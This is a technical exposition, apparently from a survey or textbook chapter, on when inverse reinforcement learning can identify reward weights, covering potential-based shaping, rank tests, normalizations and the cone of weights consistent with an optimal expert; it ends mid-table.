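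Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, show why a reward for such a variable has no effect on decisions. Let x be the exogenous variable and e the rest of the state, and suppose that the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that can depend on everything. The highest achievable value with h steps left then splits in the same way:

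V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h).

The proof is by induction on h. With one step left, the exogenous reward is the same for all actions, so it moves outside the maximization over actions. With more steps left, the future exogenous value depends on the next x, but no action changes the probabilities of the next x, so it moves outside as well. Any policy that is optimal for the remaining reward is therefore optimal for the full reward.

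Suppose that rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.6 and a dry day with probability 0.2, and that γ is 0.9. The expected discounted number of rainy days, counting today, is 4.375 if today is rainy and 2.8125 if it is dry. A weight of −2 on rainy days lowers the value of every route by 8.75 on a rainy day and by 5.625 on a dry day, so the ranking of the routes stays the same on both. This is a case of potential-based shaping, with η equal to −2 times that expected discounted number.

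Dietterich and colleagues use the result to speed up reinforcement learning by removing noise that the agent cannot control, such as customer demand on a mobile network. The same cancellation means that the observer can learn nothing about the weight on rain from the driver's trips.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as rain, no number of soft-optimal experts is enough to determine an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. This remains true if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment, as rain does in different climates. To prove it, they add a constant to the reward in all states where the variable has one particular value, then show that each expert's state values can adjust to offset this without any change in policy. The reward therefore has a separate free constant for each value of the variable.

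If the reward is linear in known features, this ambiguity remains only when some combination of the features depends on the exogenous variable alone. A feature that marks rainy days depends only on the weather, so no set of demonstrations can determine its weight while the weather is exogenous. A feature that counts minutes driven on gravel in the rain also depends on the driver's choices, because the driver can avoid gravel on wet days.

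In Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm's investment decisions, the state combines the firm's capital with a productivity shock that the firm cannot influence, which gives 400 states. With an unrestricted reward and two experts, the rank of their test matrix was 552, below the 799 needed. When they restricted the reward to three features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment), the rank was 803, which equals the required 2·400 + 3, so the experts' policies determined all three weights. The shock enters these features only through sales, which also depend on the firm's choices. Adding the shock itself as a fourth feature would raise the required rank to 804, but the rank would stay at 803.

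The missing weight does not affect the optimal policy as long as the agent cannot influence the variable. In a gridworld with random wind, Rolland and colleagues could not fully recover the reward from any number of experts, and experts beyond the fourth added no information. The reward they inferred from four experts still produced the optimal policy under a new distribution of wind. The weight on rain would matter if the driver could postpone a trip until the weather cleared.

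An observer who needs that weight can ask the driver to compare trips. Demonstrations only compare trajectories that begin in the same state, but a question can compare any two. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the weights more than unlimited demonstrations do. For example, a driver who would accept two extra hills to turn a wet trip into a dry one dislikes a rainy day at least as much as two hills.

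## Reward shaping that the features can express

A weight on rain has no effect on the driver's choices because it adds a potential-based shaping term to the reward. This term is easy to notice because it is the same for every action. Most shaping terms differ between actions and look like ordinary rewards, so an analyst can build one into the features without realizing it.

### Why shaping changes no optimal policy

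Pick any number η(s) for each state and call it the state's potential. The shaping term for taking action a in state s is

F(s,a) = η(s) − γE[η(s')].

Cao and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with showing in 1999 that adding such a term to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the discounted terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[η(s₀) − γη(s₁)] + γ[η(s₁) − γη(s₂)] + γ²[η(s₂) − γη(s₃)] + … = η(s₀).

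Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms sum to η(s₀) − γ^T η(s_T), because the potentials in between each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. The second term shrinks to zero as T grows, since γ is below 1 and the potentials of finitely many states are bounded. Shaping therefore adds η(s₀) to the value of every policy that starts in s₀, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so the argument also covers a soft-optimal expert.

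Conversely, if the agent can't influence a reward's expected discounted total from any state, that reward is a shaping term. Let F be such a reward and η(s) its total from state s. Taking action a in s and then following any policy gives an expected total of F(s,a) + γE[η(s')]. This must equal η(s), so F(s,a) = η(s) − γE[η(s')], which has the form of a shaping term.

### One free number per state

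At temperature β, a soft-optimal policy satisfies

β ln π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of state s with future entropy bonuses included. Moving the values to the other side gives

r(s,a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

So every reward that explains the policy equals β ln π plus a shaping term whose potential is V. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that β ln π itself explains the policy. Under this reward every state has value zero, because the action probabilities sum to one. Shaping doesn't change the policy, so adding a shaping term with any potential to β ln π gives another reward that fits. This is Cao and colleagues' theorem that the state values can be chosen freely, and it means that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity when the reward is unrestricted.

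A potential on n states has n free values, and when γ < 1, different potentials always give different shaping terms. If two potentials gave the same shaping term, their difference δ would satisfy δ(s) = γE[δ(s')] for every state and action. The largest absolute value of δ would then be at most γ times itself, so δ must be zero.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a random problem that has 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave a fitting algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted policy matched the true one to within a few parts in ten thousand, but the fitted reward was clearly wrong. More demonstrations could not have helped, because the algorithm already had the exact policy.

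The result depends on the entropy bonus and on the absence of binding constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give two counterexamples in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent at temperature 1 chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and without constraints would take the better one 88% of the time. If a safety rule caps that action at 75%, an observer who ignores the rule infers a reward difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of 2. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. The second example replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty on squared probabilities. The agent then never takes the worse action, so its behaviour again gives only a lower bound on the difference.

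### A test for shaping in the reward span

If the reward is linear, the expert is soft-optimal without constraints, and every state can be reached, then the weights w and w + v give the same policy exactly when Φv is a shaping term.

Two matrices turn this into a calculation. Both have one row per state-action pair and one column per state. In E, each row has a 1 in the column of the present state and zeros elsewhere, and in P, each row lists the probabilities of the next state. The shaping terms are then the vectors (E − γP)η, so they form the column space of E − γP, which has dimension n. An unidentified direction is a non-zero v that satisfies

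Φv = (E − γP)η for some η.

Placing two matrices side by side gives a rank equal to the sum of their ranks minus the dimension of the overlap between their column spaces. The overlap is therefore zero exactly when

rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + rank(E − γP).

This is Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's sufficient condition without the columns for safety constraints. Without them, the condition is also necessary, because any overlap gives a second reward in the span with the same policy.

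The same matrix gives the number of unidentified directions:

d + n − rank[Φ, E − γP].

This is the dimension of the set of pairs (v, η) that solve the equation above, and each v is paired with only one η. Collinear features, for which Φv and η are both zero, account for d − rank Φ of these dimensions, and shaping accounts for the other rank Φ + n − rank[Φ, E − γP].

With k actions in each state, the matrix has nk rows, so its rank can't exceed nk. Having more than n(k − 1) features therefore always leaves some weights undetermined. With fewer features, random ones would almost never overlap with the shaping terms, but people tend to choose features that describe where the agent is and where it is going, and these overlap much more often.

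The test requires the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but no demonstrations. If a feature depends on the next state, the analyst first averages it over the possible next states. Two features with the same average then become identical columns, even if they differ on individual transitions.

### Two states and three features

In a two-state example, an agent can stay in its present state or switch to the other. Both actions always succeed, and γ is 0.9. The table lists three possible features and the shaping terms for two potentials.

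| State and action | In state 1 | Switching | Arriving in state 1 | Shaping, η = (1, 0) | Shaping, η = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2, switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The features "in state 1" and "switching", together with the two shaping columns, form a matrix of rank 4. All four columns are therefore linearly independent, so the policy determines both weights.

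Suppose that the true weights are x = 1 on being in state 1 and y = −1 on switching. At temperature 1, the soft-optimal agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.919 and leaves state 2 with probability 0.604. The corresponding log-odds are 2.423 and 0.423. If D is the value of state 1 minus the value of state 2, then

−y + 0.9D = 2.423

y + 0.9D = 0.423,

so y = −1 and D ≈ 1.581. To find x, the observer uses the value equation for staying in each state. Subtracting one from the other gives

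0.1D = x − ln 0.919 + ln 0.396,

where 0.396 is the probability of staying in state 2. The solution is x = 1.

Now add "arriving in state 1", with weight z. Staying in state 1 counts as arriving there. The table shows that

"in state 1" − 0.9 × "arriving in state 1" = (0.1, 1, 0, −0.9),

which is the shaping term for η = (1, 0). The three features are linearly independent, but the combined matrix still has rank 4, so the count is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 unidentified direction.

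This happens because, after the start, the agent is in state 1 only if it arrived there one step earlier. Whatever the agent does, its discounted time in state 1 therefore equals 0.9 times the discounted number of arrivals, plus 1 if it starts there. The weights (x, y, z) = (1, −1, 0), (0, −1, 0.9) and (−1, −1, 1.8) all produce the same policy, although the last set describes an agent that dislikes being in state 1 but likes arriving there. The observer can still determine y and the combination 0.9x + z.

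Pairing a feature with its next-step value leaves some direction unidentified in a problem of any size. In a problem with only four rows, any third independent feature would also do this.

### Feature sets that let shaping back in

Features with a separate indicator for every state-action pair can express every reward, including all n shaping directions. Indicators for states alone can express fewer rewards, but they sum to a constant, so they can still express a constant reward.

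Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two sets of state indicators in a grid with 36 cells, four actions and two safety constraints. Indicators for the 20 boundary cells passed the researchers' rank test, and the algorithm recovered the reward almost exactly. Indicators for all 36 cells failed, and the recovered reward differed slightly from the true one. The larger set could express a constant reward, and it could express both safety costs because each cost was 1 on a group of cells and 0 elsewhere.

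The problem also arises when the features include both a quantity's current value and its expected value one step later, such as a car's current speed and its expected next speed. If f(s) and E[f(s')] are both features, their span contains f(s) − γE[f(s')].

Progress towards a goal can hide the same pairing. Let d(s) be the distance to the goal, and define progress as d(s) − E[d(s')]. If γ is 1 and the potential at the end of the trip is zero, progress is a shaping term by itself, since the total progress on any completed trip is the initial distance. With γ = 0.9 its discounted total depends on how quickly the agent moves, so it is not a shaping term. But if distance is a feature as well, then

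0.9 × progress + 0.1 × distance = d(s) − 0.9E[d(s')],

which is one. A driver who goes from 5 km away to 4 km away scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 on the left, and 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 on the right.

**Quadratic rewards.** Linear-quadratic control assumes that the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus noise, and that the reward is quadratic. Let s be a room's deviation from its target temperature and a the change that a heater makes, so that s' = s + a + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The six features of a general quadratic reward are s², sa, a², s, a and 1. With γ = 0.9, the potentials s², s and 1 give

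s² − 0.9E[s'²] = 0.1s² − 1.8sa − 0.9a² − 0.9σ²

s − 0.9E[s'] = 0.1s − 0.9a

1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

All three are combinations of the six features, so three directions are unidentified. Cao and colleagues prove the general result that, for a one-dimensional state, a policy determines a quadratic reward only up to the three coefficients of a quadratic potential. Their printed formula for the linear coefficient contains γμ_s + 1, where μ_s is the effect of the current state on the next, but their first theorem gives γμ_s − 1.

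Dropping the product sa from the features reduces the number of unidentified directions to two, because the reward can no longer express the shaping term from s². If the only features are s² and a², as in the textbook problem of keeping a system near its target with little control effort, the policy determines both weights.

When the features depend only on the state, the reward can contain a shaping term only if E[η(s')] is the same for every action in a given state. If moves are deterministic, any two states reachable from the same previous state must therefore have equal potentials. Cao and colleagues call such states linked, along with any states connected by a chain of these pairs. If all states are linked, the potential must be constant, so a state-only reward is determined up to a constant.

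A chessboard fails this condition if every move goes to a square that shares an edge with the current one. Each move from a white square leads to a black one and each move from a black square leads to a white one, so no white square is linked to a black one. Adding c to the reward on white squares and subtracting c/γ on black squares doesn't change the optimal policy, because each gain on a white square cancels the discounted loss on the next move. An analyst who uses colour as a feature therefore can't learn its weight.

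This also explains what Shehab and colleagues observed on their open 5-by-5 grid. The agent's reward could be identified up to a constant when the agent could sometimes stay in place, but not when those self-transitions were removed. Without them, if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour.

### An intercept, and trips that end

Regression models usually include an intercept, a feature that equals 1 everywhere. In an endless discounted problem, its weight is always unidentified because a constant reward c is the shaping term for the constant potential η = c/(1 − γ), since c/(1 − γ) − γc/(1 − γ) = c. Category indicators can also add up to an intercept. If every stretch of road is either gravel or tarmac, the two indicators sum to 1, and raising both weights by the same amount changes no decision.

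A constant is no longer harmless when the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, as with a charge per minute on a slow route. The rank test handles this correctly only if the matrix includes the end state. Suppose that an agent on the road can continue or finish, and that after finishing it stays in an end state where every feature is zero. The intercept is then 1 for continuing, 1 for finishing and 0 in the end state. Let η_r be the potential on the road and η_e the potential at the end. For the intercept to be a shaping term, three equations must hold:

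0.1η_r = 1

η_r − 0.9η_e = 1

0.1η_e = 0.

The top two equations give η_r = η_e = 10, which contradicts the last equation. So the intercept isn't a shaping term, and the observer can learn its weight. An analyst who left out the end state would drop the last equation and wrongly conclude that the weight is unidentifiable. In general, if the agent receives nothing after an episode ends, any allowed potential must be zero in the end state.

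### A fixed number of steps

If every episode lasts exactly T steps, an intercept again has no effect on the expert's behaviour, because it adds the same total to every episode. Most other shaping terms become detectable, because the expert now has a different policy at each step and the observer can compare how it behaves early in the episode and near the end.

Shehab and colleagues analyse this case for a reward that doesn't change over time. A change F of the reward preserves the policy if there are potentials η_t, one set for each time step, such that

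F(s,a) = η_t(s) − γE[η_{t+1}(s')] for every t from 0 to T − 1, with η_T = 0.

The equations apply only to states the agent can reach at time t. At the last step they require F(s,a) = η_{T−1}(s), so F can't depend on the action in any state the agent can reach by then. An infinite-horizon problem has no last step, so a shaping term may vary with the action.

Let K be the set of all F that satisfy these equations. Theorem 16 in the paper states that the linear rewards consistent with a policy are those that lie in both the full set of consistent rewards and the column space of Φ. If the two sets don't meet, no linear reward explains the policy. Theorem 17 applies the same intersection to the ambiguity, so two linear rewards give the same policy exactly when their difference lies in both K and the reward span. With a matrix B whose columns are a basis of K, the number of unidentified directions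 becomes

d + dim K − rank[Φ, B].

In the two-state example, a fixed horizon of two or more steps removes the ambiguity among all three features. On the last step, the agent can still earn a reward for arriving in state 1 but has no time left to earn one for being there. Its final choice therefore distinguishes the two weights, if the observer sees the policy at each step and knows that the agent receives nothing afterwards.

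This advantage disappears if the reward may change from step to step. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can then choose a value for every state at every time before the last and find a reward to match. When the reward stays fixed, their test for whether the policy determines the reward takes exponentially more computation as the horizon grows. Shehab and colleagues' linear-algebra version takes only polynomial time.

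Shehab and colleagues applied this test, with a horizon of 15 steps, to the landmark grid, which has walls, a burger joint and a charging station. The overlap between K and the reward span was zero for three of the four placements. For the first placement, they report that the overlap consists of all constant rewards.

They then write that the constant vector is outside the reward span for all four placements, and conclude that the true reward is exactly recoverable. This contradicts their result for the first placement, since a vector in the overlap must lie in the span.

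The span of the distances to the two landmarks contains a nonzero constant if and only if the landmarks are in opposite corners of the grid. A horizontal move increases or decreases each distance by exactly 1, so a weighted sum of the distances stays constant across a row only if the weights are equal and the landmarks are in the leftmost and rightmost columns, or the weights are opposite and the landmarks share a column. Likewise, for vertical moves, equal weights require landmarks in the top and bottom rows, and opposite weights require landmarks in the same row. One pair of weights can meet both conditions only if the landmarks are in opposite corners or in the same cell, and in the same cell the weighted sum is zero.

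If the first placement has the landmarks in opposite corners, the reported overlap is correct and the reward is determined only up to an added constant. Otherwise, the reported overlap is wrong and the reward can be recovered exactly. The paper's claim that every placement makes the reward "strongly identifiable" holds in both cases, because its definition allows an added constant.

### Normalizations that fix the potential

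An analyst who needs to report a single reward can impose extra equations until only one potential satisfies them. Economists have long done this by assuming that one action, such as doing nothing, earns zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the idea. The analyst chooses a distribution m(a|s) over the actions in each state and a target g(s), and requires that

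Σ_a m(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The economists' rule puts all the weight on one action, called the anchor. Equal weights and a target of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero. If m is the expert's own policy, the analyst can estimate g from separate data on outcomes. For example, hospital records might give the average result for each kind of patient under standard care. The analyst can also specify h(s), the value of following m from state s. This is the same as setting g(s) = h(s) − γE[h(s')], with the action drawn from m.

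These equations always select exactly one reward. Start from β ln π and add a shaping term with potential η. The normalization then requires

η(s) = g(s) − Σ_a m(a|s) β ln π(a|s) + γ Σ_a m(a|s) E[η(s')].

This is the standard equation for the value of policy m when the reward is g − β ln π, and it has a single solution because γ is below 1. The analyst can therefore estimate the expert's policy with a classifier and then solve for η by regression.

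In the paper's experiments, this method, called GenPQR, recovered the normalized reward more accurately than the earlier DeepPQR, which relies on a fixed anchor action that appears often in the data. GenPQR also stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. This accuracy is measured against the reward that the normalization selects, which equals the expert's reward only if the imposed equations hold for the expert.

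The two-state agent shows how much a normalized reward can differ from the actual one. The agent's actual reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and −1 for each switch. Suppose an analyst uses "stay" as the anchor and gives it a reward of zero in both states. The normalized reward for switching is then −10 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. Both rewards lead the agent to stay in state 1 with probability 0.919 and leave state 2 with probability 0.604.

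With all three features, the anchored reward has weights (−9, −1, 9), so the normalization reverses the sign of the weight on being in state 1. With only the first two features, no weights can produce the anchored reward. The rank test already showed that the weights on those two features are unique, so the anchor is unnecessary and adds a false equation. Normalizing every state imposes n equations, but identifying a linear reward requires only as many as there are unidentified directions. With three features, one equation is enough. For instance, the analyst could set the weight on arriving in state 1 to zero, which here happens to return the true weights.

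The choice of normalization doesn't affect comparisons between policies as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. The 2025 paper proves that, under this condition, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that explains the expert. Shaping adds η(s) to both values, which cancels when they are subtracted. Starting in state 1, always staying has a value 14.74 higher than always switching under the agent's true reward, the anchored reward and β ln π. If γ falls to 0.5, the difference becomes 2.67 under the true reward but 8 under the anchored reward.

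## The cone of weights under which an optimal expert's choices are best

When an expert is soft-optimal, its choice frequencies give equations on the weights, and the shaping test finds every unidentified direction. An optimal expert's choices, such as a driver taking route B every morning, give only inequalities, so many weight vectors can fit even when the features contain no shaping term.

### From best actions to inequalities

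Let a* be the expert's action in state s, and let μ(s,a) again be the feature expectations of taking action a once and then following the expert's policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterized all the rewards that make a policy optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for linear rewards: the policy is optimal exactly when

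w·[μ(s,a*) − μ(s,a)] ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

If the inequality failed in some state, the expert could do better by taking a there and then returning to its usual policy. The converse is less obvious, because the inequality only considers policies that depart from the expert's for a single step. To prove it, write V(s) = w·μ(s,a*) for the value of the expert's policy. The inequality becomes

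V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] for every action a.

Now follow any other policy and apply this at each step:

V(s₀) ≥ E[r₀] + γE[V(s₁)] ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁] + γ²E[V(s₂)] ≥ …

The right-hand side approaches the total discounted reward of the other policy, so no policy can beat the expert's.

A problem with n states and k actions in each has n(k − 1) inequalities to check. A 9-by-9 grid with four moves in each cell has 243 inequalities but about 6 × 10⁴⁸ deterministic policies.

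If the features depend only on the state, Brown and Niekum's matrix version gives all the inequalities at once:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here Φ has one row per state, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a contains those for always taking action a. The entries of the inverse matrix are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state.

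### Why the weights form a cone

If two weight vectors satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and any non-negative multiple of either. The consistent weights therefore form a convex cone. For example, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 1) both make route B best, so every weighted average of them does too. Every policy's cone contains w = 0, because any weight vector can be multiplied by zero.

For some policies, the cone contains only the zero weights. Suppose the driver always takes a fourth route with 1.5 minutes of gravel and 2.5 hills, although A, B and C are open. No non-zero weights make this route best, so either the driver is not optimal or the reward depends on something other than gravel and hills.

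A cone can also contain whole lines. If v is an unidentified direction, adding or subtracting any multiple of v changes no comparison between actions, so v and −v both satisfy the inequalities. One such direction changes only the weight on the unavoidable fee.

Conversely, suppose that v and −v are both in the cone. Then v·μ(s,a) is the same for every action in a state, so the agent can't influence the expected total of the reward Φv, and by the earlier argument Φv is a shaping term. The lines in the cone are therefore exactly the unidentified directions that the rank test finds for a soft-optimal expert. An optimal expert's choices leave the same directions undetermined, and the width of the cone in all the other directions adds further ambiguity.

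### When the record covers only some states

If an observer has not seen the expert act in every state, fewer inequalities constrain the weights, so the cone is larger. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns, where γ is 0.9 and the top left cell is the goal. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white, and each colour has its own weight.

From the top right cell, the agent can reach the goal in two moves through the grey cell or in four moves around it. The expert goes around, so

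w_white(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w_white(1 + γ²) + γw_grey,

which simplifies to 2.539w_white ≥ w_grey. The full policy also implies w_white ≤ 0, since an agent that liked white cells would delay reaching the goal. A grey cell must therefore be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one.

A demonstration from a cell where the grey path is no shorter than the white one implies only that w_grey ≤ w_white ≤ 0, so the two colours could be equally bad. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a cone spanning 45 degrees in the plane of the two weights, while the cone for the full policy spans 21.5 degrees. A single demonstration from the top right cell would have given the smaller cone.

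Even for a demonstrated state, μ(s,a) depends on what the expert would do after taking the rejected action. Brown and Niekum can calculate it because they know the whole policy. An observer with only a partial record may not be able to, and the set of weights consistent with that record may then not be convex.

Suppose turning right at a junction leads to route B, while turning left leads to a second junction with a choice between A and C. The observer sees the driver turn left but then loses sight of the car. The weights (1, 2) fit because they make A worth −4 and B worth −5. The weights (3, 0.5) also fit because they make C worth −2.5 and B worth −4. But under their average, (2, 1.25), B is the best route, so the driver would have turned right. If the observer also saw the second turn, they would know which route the driver chose over the others, and the set of weights that fit would be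 a cone again.

### Experts who are nearly optimal

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, allow the expert to fall short of the best value by up to ε. Each inequality then has −ε on the right-hand side instead of zero, and the resulting set is still convex but no longer a cone. With ε = 1, the weights (1, 2) are consistent with always taking B, since A is one unit better. Doubling the weights to (2, 4) makes A two units better, so they are not consistent with that choice. An error allowance therefore means little until the analyst fixes the scale of the weights, and Huang and colleagues keep each weight between −1 and 1.

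*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* combines several imperfect experts by keeping only the rewards that satisfy every expert's inequalities. It normalizes rewards to be non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs. Suppose earlier experts together visited m pairs, and a new expert spends a share α of its discounted time on other pairs. Adding the new expert makes the set of remaining rewards strictly smaller if that expert's error allowance is below α/m.

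This is because a reward of 1/m on each pair the earlier experts visited makes all of them optimal, while the new expert falls short by α/m. If the earlier experts visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, its allowance must be below 0.004 to rule that reward out. This guarantee is for unrestricted rewards; with linear features, the set of weights may stay the same, because the features may be unable to express the reward that the new expert rules out.

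### The size of the cone depends on the units

For the driver who always takes B, the inequalities are 3a − 2b ≥ 0 and 3b − a ≥ 0. Adding the first to three times the second gives 7b ≥ 0, and adding three times the first to twice the second gives 7a ≥ 0. The driver therefore can't enjoy gravel or hills, although the observer assumed nothing about the signs. Leaving out the case a = b = 0, the inequalities say that

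1/3 ≤ b/a ≤ 3/2.

The expert's choices are best under weights that make a hill as bad as 20 to 90 seconds of gravel. The directions of these weights in the plane range from 18.4 to 56.3 degrees, an arc of 37.9 degrees, or 10.5% of all directions.

This percentage depends on the units used to measure the features, so it is not a reliable measure of how much the observer doesn't know. Suppose the observer measures climbing in units ten times smaller, so that B has 20 units and C has 50. The weight on climbing becomes ten times smaller, and the ratio of the weights now lies between 1/30 and 3/20. The arc shrinks to 6.6 degrees, or 1.8% of all directions, although the observer has learned nothing. Other units could make the arc arbitrarily narrow, or widen it to at most 39.5 degrees.

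Changing units can also reverse which of two drivers has the wider arc, so neither driver's weights are more ambiguous in any absolute sense. If a second driver's trips imply 2 ≤ b/a ≤ 10, that driver's arc is 20.9 degrees in the original units, narrower than the first driver's 37.9. In the smaller units, the second driver's arc is 33.7 degrees, wider than the first driver's 6.6.

Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the consistent set inside a ball of radius one, while an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes estimates the share of a cube, with sides from −1 to 1, that the set fills. The two measures differ even with the same units. In two dimensions, where the ball is a disc and the cube is a square, the route cone fills 10.5% of the disc but 12.5% of the square.

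If one cone lies inside another, it is narrower in any units, because rescaling the features preserves containment. For example, suppose the driver with a = b = 1 also says A is better than C. This adds 5b ≥ 4a and raises the lower limit on b/a from 1/3 to 0.8, which narrows the range in any units. The driver's trips could never reveal this preference, because choosing B shows only how each rejected route compares with B.

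Larian and colleagues have a result of this kind, which is that unlimited comparisons narrow down the weights more than unlimited demonstrations do. They also find that demonstrations leave the smallest volume of possible weights when the observer can make only five queries, because one demonstration compares the chosen behaviour with many alternatives at once. This second ranking uses volumes, so it could change if the features were rescaled.

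### Corners, edges and curves

The width of the cone can be explained geometrically. If a driver chooses randomly among routes A, B and C, the expected features are a weighted average of the routes' features, and the possible averages fill the triangle with corners (4, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 5). In general, the achievable feature expectations form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and each corner comes from a deterministic policy.

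If the weight vector w is drawn as an arrow from the expert's point, the expert is optimal exactly when no achievable point lies further in the arrow's direction. Such an arrow is called an outward normal, and the set of all such arrows is the normal cone at that point. At a corner of a triangle, the normal cone spans 180 degrees minus the corner's angle. The angle at B is 142.1 degrees, so the cone there spans the 37.9 degrees found above. Changing the unit for hills stretches the triangle vertically, which changes the angles at its corners.

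The sharper corners have wider cones, 162.3 degrees at A and 159.8 at C. A driver who always takes A therefore reveals much less than one who always takes B. Route A is best both for a driver with (a, b) = (1, 2), who dislikes both features, and for one with (−1, −0.5), who enjoys both. Route B is a compromise between gravel and hills, so it is best only for drivers who dislike both.

If an optimal driver sometimes takes A and sometimes B, the two must have equal reward, so 3a = 2b. The driver's average then lies on an edge of the triangle, and the normal cone there is a single ray with b/a = 3/2. If the average lies inside the triangle, the driver can be optimal only under w = 0.

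Huang and colleagues use this geometry to test a weight vector without listing every policy. They solve the planning problem for those weights and compare the best value with the expert's. If the expert's value is lower, the optimal policy gives an inequality that rules out those weights. This test uses only the expert's overall feature expectations, so it doesn't restrict what the expert would do in states it never reaches. If the expert reaches every state, the test gives the same cone as the inequalities for individual actions.

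If the boundary of the achievable set were smooth at the expert's point, as on a circle, it would have only one outward normal there, and the point would determine the weights up to scale. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, assume a smooth boundary in some of their proofs. But their environments have finitely many states and actions, so with two or more features the achievable set has corners or flat sides, and the assumption can hold only approximately.

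Adding alternatives close to the expert's choice can narrow the cone toward a single ray. Suppose the driver can also take a route with 1.1 minutes of gravel and 1.818 hills, or one with 0.9 minutes of gravel and 2.222 hills. On both routes, as on B, gravel times hills equals 2. A driver who still chooses B must have b/a between 0.45 and 0.55. If the driver could take any route with this product, choosing B would imply that b/a is exactly 1/2. Rejecting a route slightly different from B narrows the cone much more than rejecting one that is worse in every way.

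### How an entropy bonus removes the inequalities

The soft-optimal driver averages 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills. This point lies inside the triangle, where the normal cone contains only zero, but the observer could still determine the weights.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers both kinds of expert in one theorem. Suppose that the expert maximizes reward minus a convex penalty on its behaviour, possibly under safety constraints. As long as some behaviour satisfies the constraints with room to spare, a reward explains the expert exactly when it is the sum of four parts:

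- a gradient of the penalty at the expert's behaviour;
- any shaping term;
- a non-negative multiple of the cost in each safety constraint that the expert only just satisfies;
- a non-positive amount for each state-action pair that the expert never uses.

An unconstrained optimal expert has no penalty, so only the shaping term and the amounts for unused pairs remain. In the route example, those amounts are −(3a − 2b) for A and −(3b − a) for C, and the cone is the set of weights for which neither amount is positive. In a state the expert never reaches, every action is unused, so lowering the reward for all of them would not change the demonstrations.

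For a soft-optimal expert, the penalty is the negative of the entropy bonus. Giving an unused action a small probability ε raises the bonus by roughly −βε ln ε and lowers the reward by at most a fixed multiple of ε. When ε is small enough, the bonus rises by more than the reward falls, however bad the action is. The expert therefore uses every action in the states it reaches. If it can reach every state, no state-action pair is unused, and without binding constraints only the shaping ambiguity remains.

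Penalizing half the sum of the squared probabilities doesn't have this effect. With two actions whose rewards differ by D, an expert with this penalty takes the better one with probability (1 + D)/2 if D is at most 1, and always takes it if D is larger. When D = 0.6, the expert takes the better action 80% of the time, and the observer can recover D exactly. When D = 2, as in the earlier example, the observer learns only that D is at least 1. Removing the inequalities therefore requires a penalty that becomes infinitely steep as an action's probability approaches zero, not just randomness.

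A binding safety rule brings back a cone even with an entropy bonus, as the earlier 75% cap did. With linear features, the weights become more ambiguous only if some of the extra rewards the rule allows lie in the reward span.

### Removing redundant inequalities

Many inequalities follow from others. Suppose that a new route E has five minutes of gravel and five hills. Choosing B over E implies 4a + 3b ≥ 0, but

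4a + 3b = (15/7)(3a − 2b) + (17/7)(3b − a).

Both terms on the right are already non-negative, so E adds no information. In Brown and Niekum's small grid, the five cells outside the goal each have three rejected actions. This gives 15 inequalities, but two of these inequalities determine the whole cone.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear expression under linear inequalities, can find the redundant inequalities. Brown and Niekum first scale each inequality's vector to length one and discard duplicates and vectors of zeros. They then set aside one inequality at a time and check whether any weights satisfy the others but violate it. If none do, they remove it before testing the next, and one pass through the list is enough to find every redundant inequality.

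### How few demonstrations can fix the cone

Each demonstration gives some of the inequalities that define the full policy's cone. Finding the fewest demonstrations that give all of them is a set-cover problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm repeatedly chooses the demonstration that adds the most missing inequalities.

They compared it with Cakmak and Lopes's method, which chooses demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the cone. The test used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A standard algorithm then inferred the weights, and the researchers counted the states where the resulting policy chose a wrong action:

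| Choice of demonstrations | Average pairs | Wrong actions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
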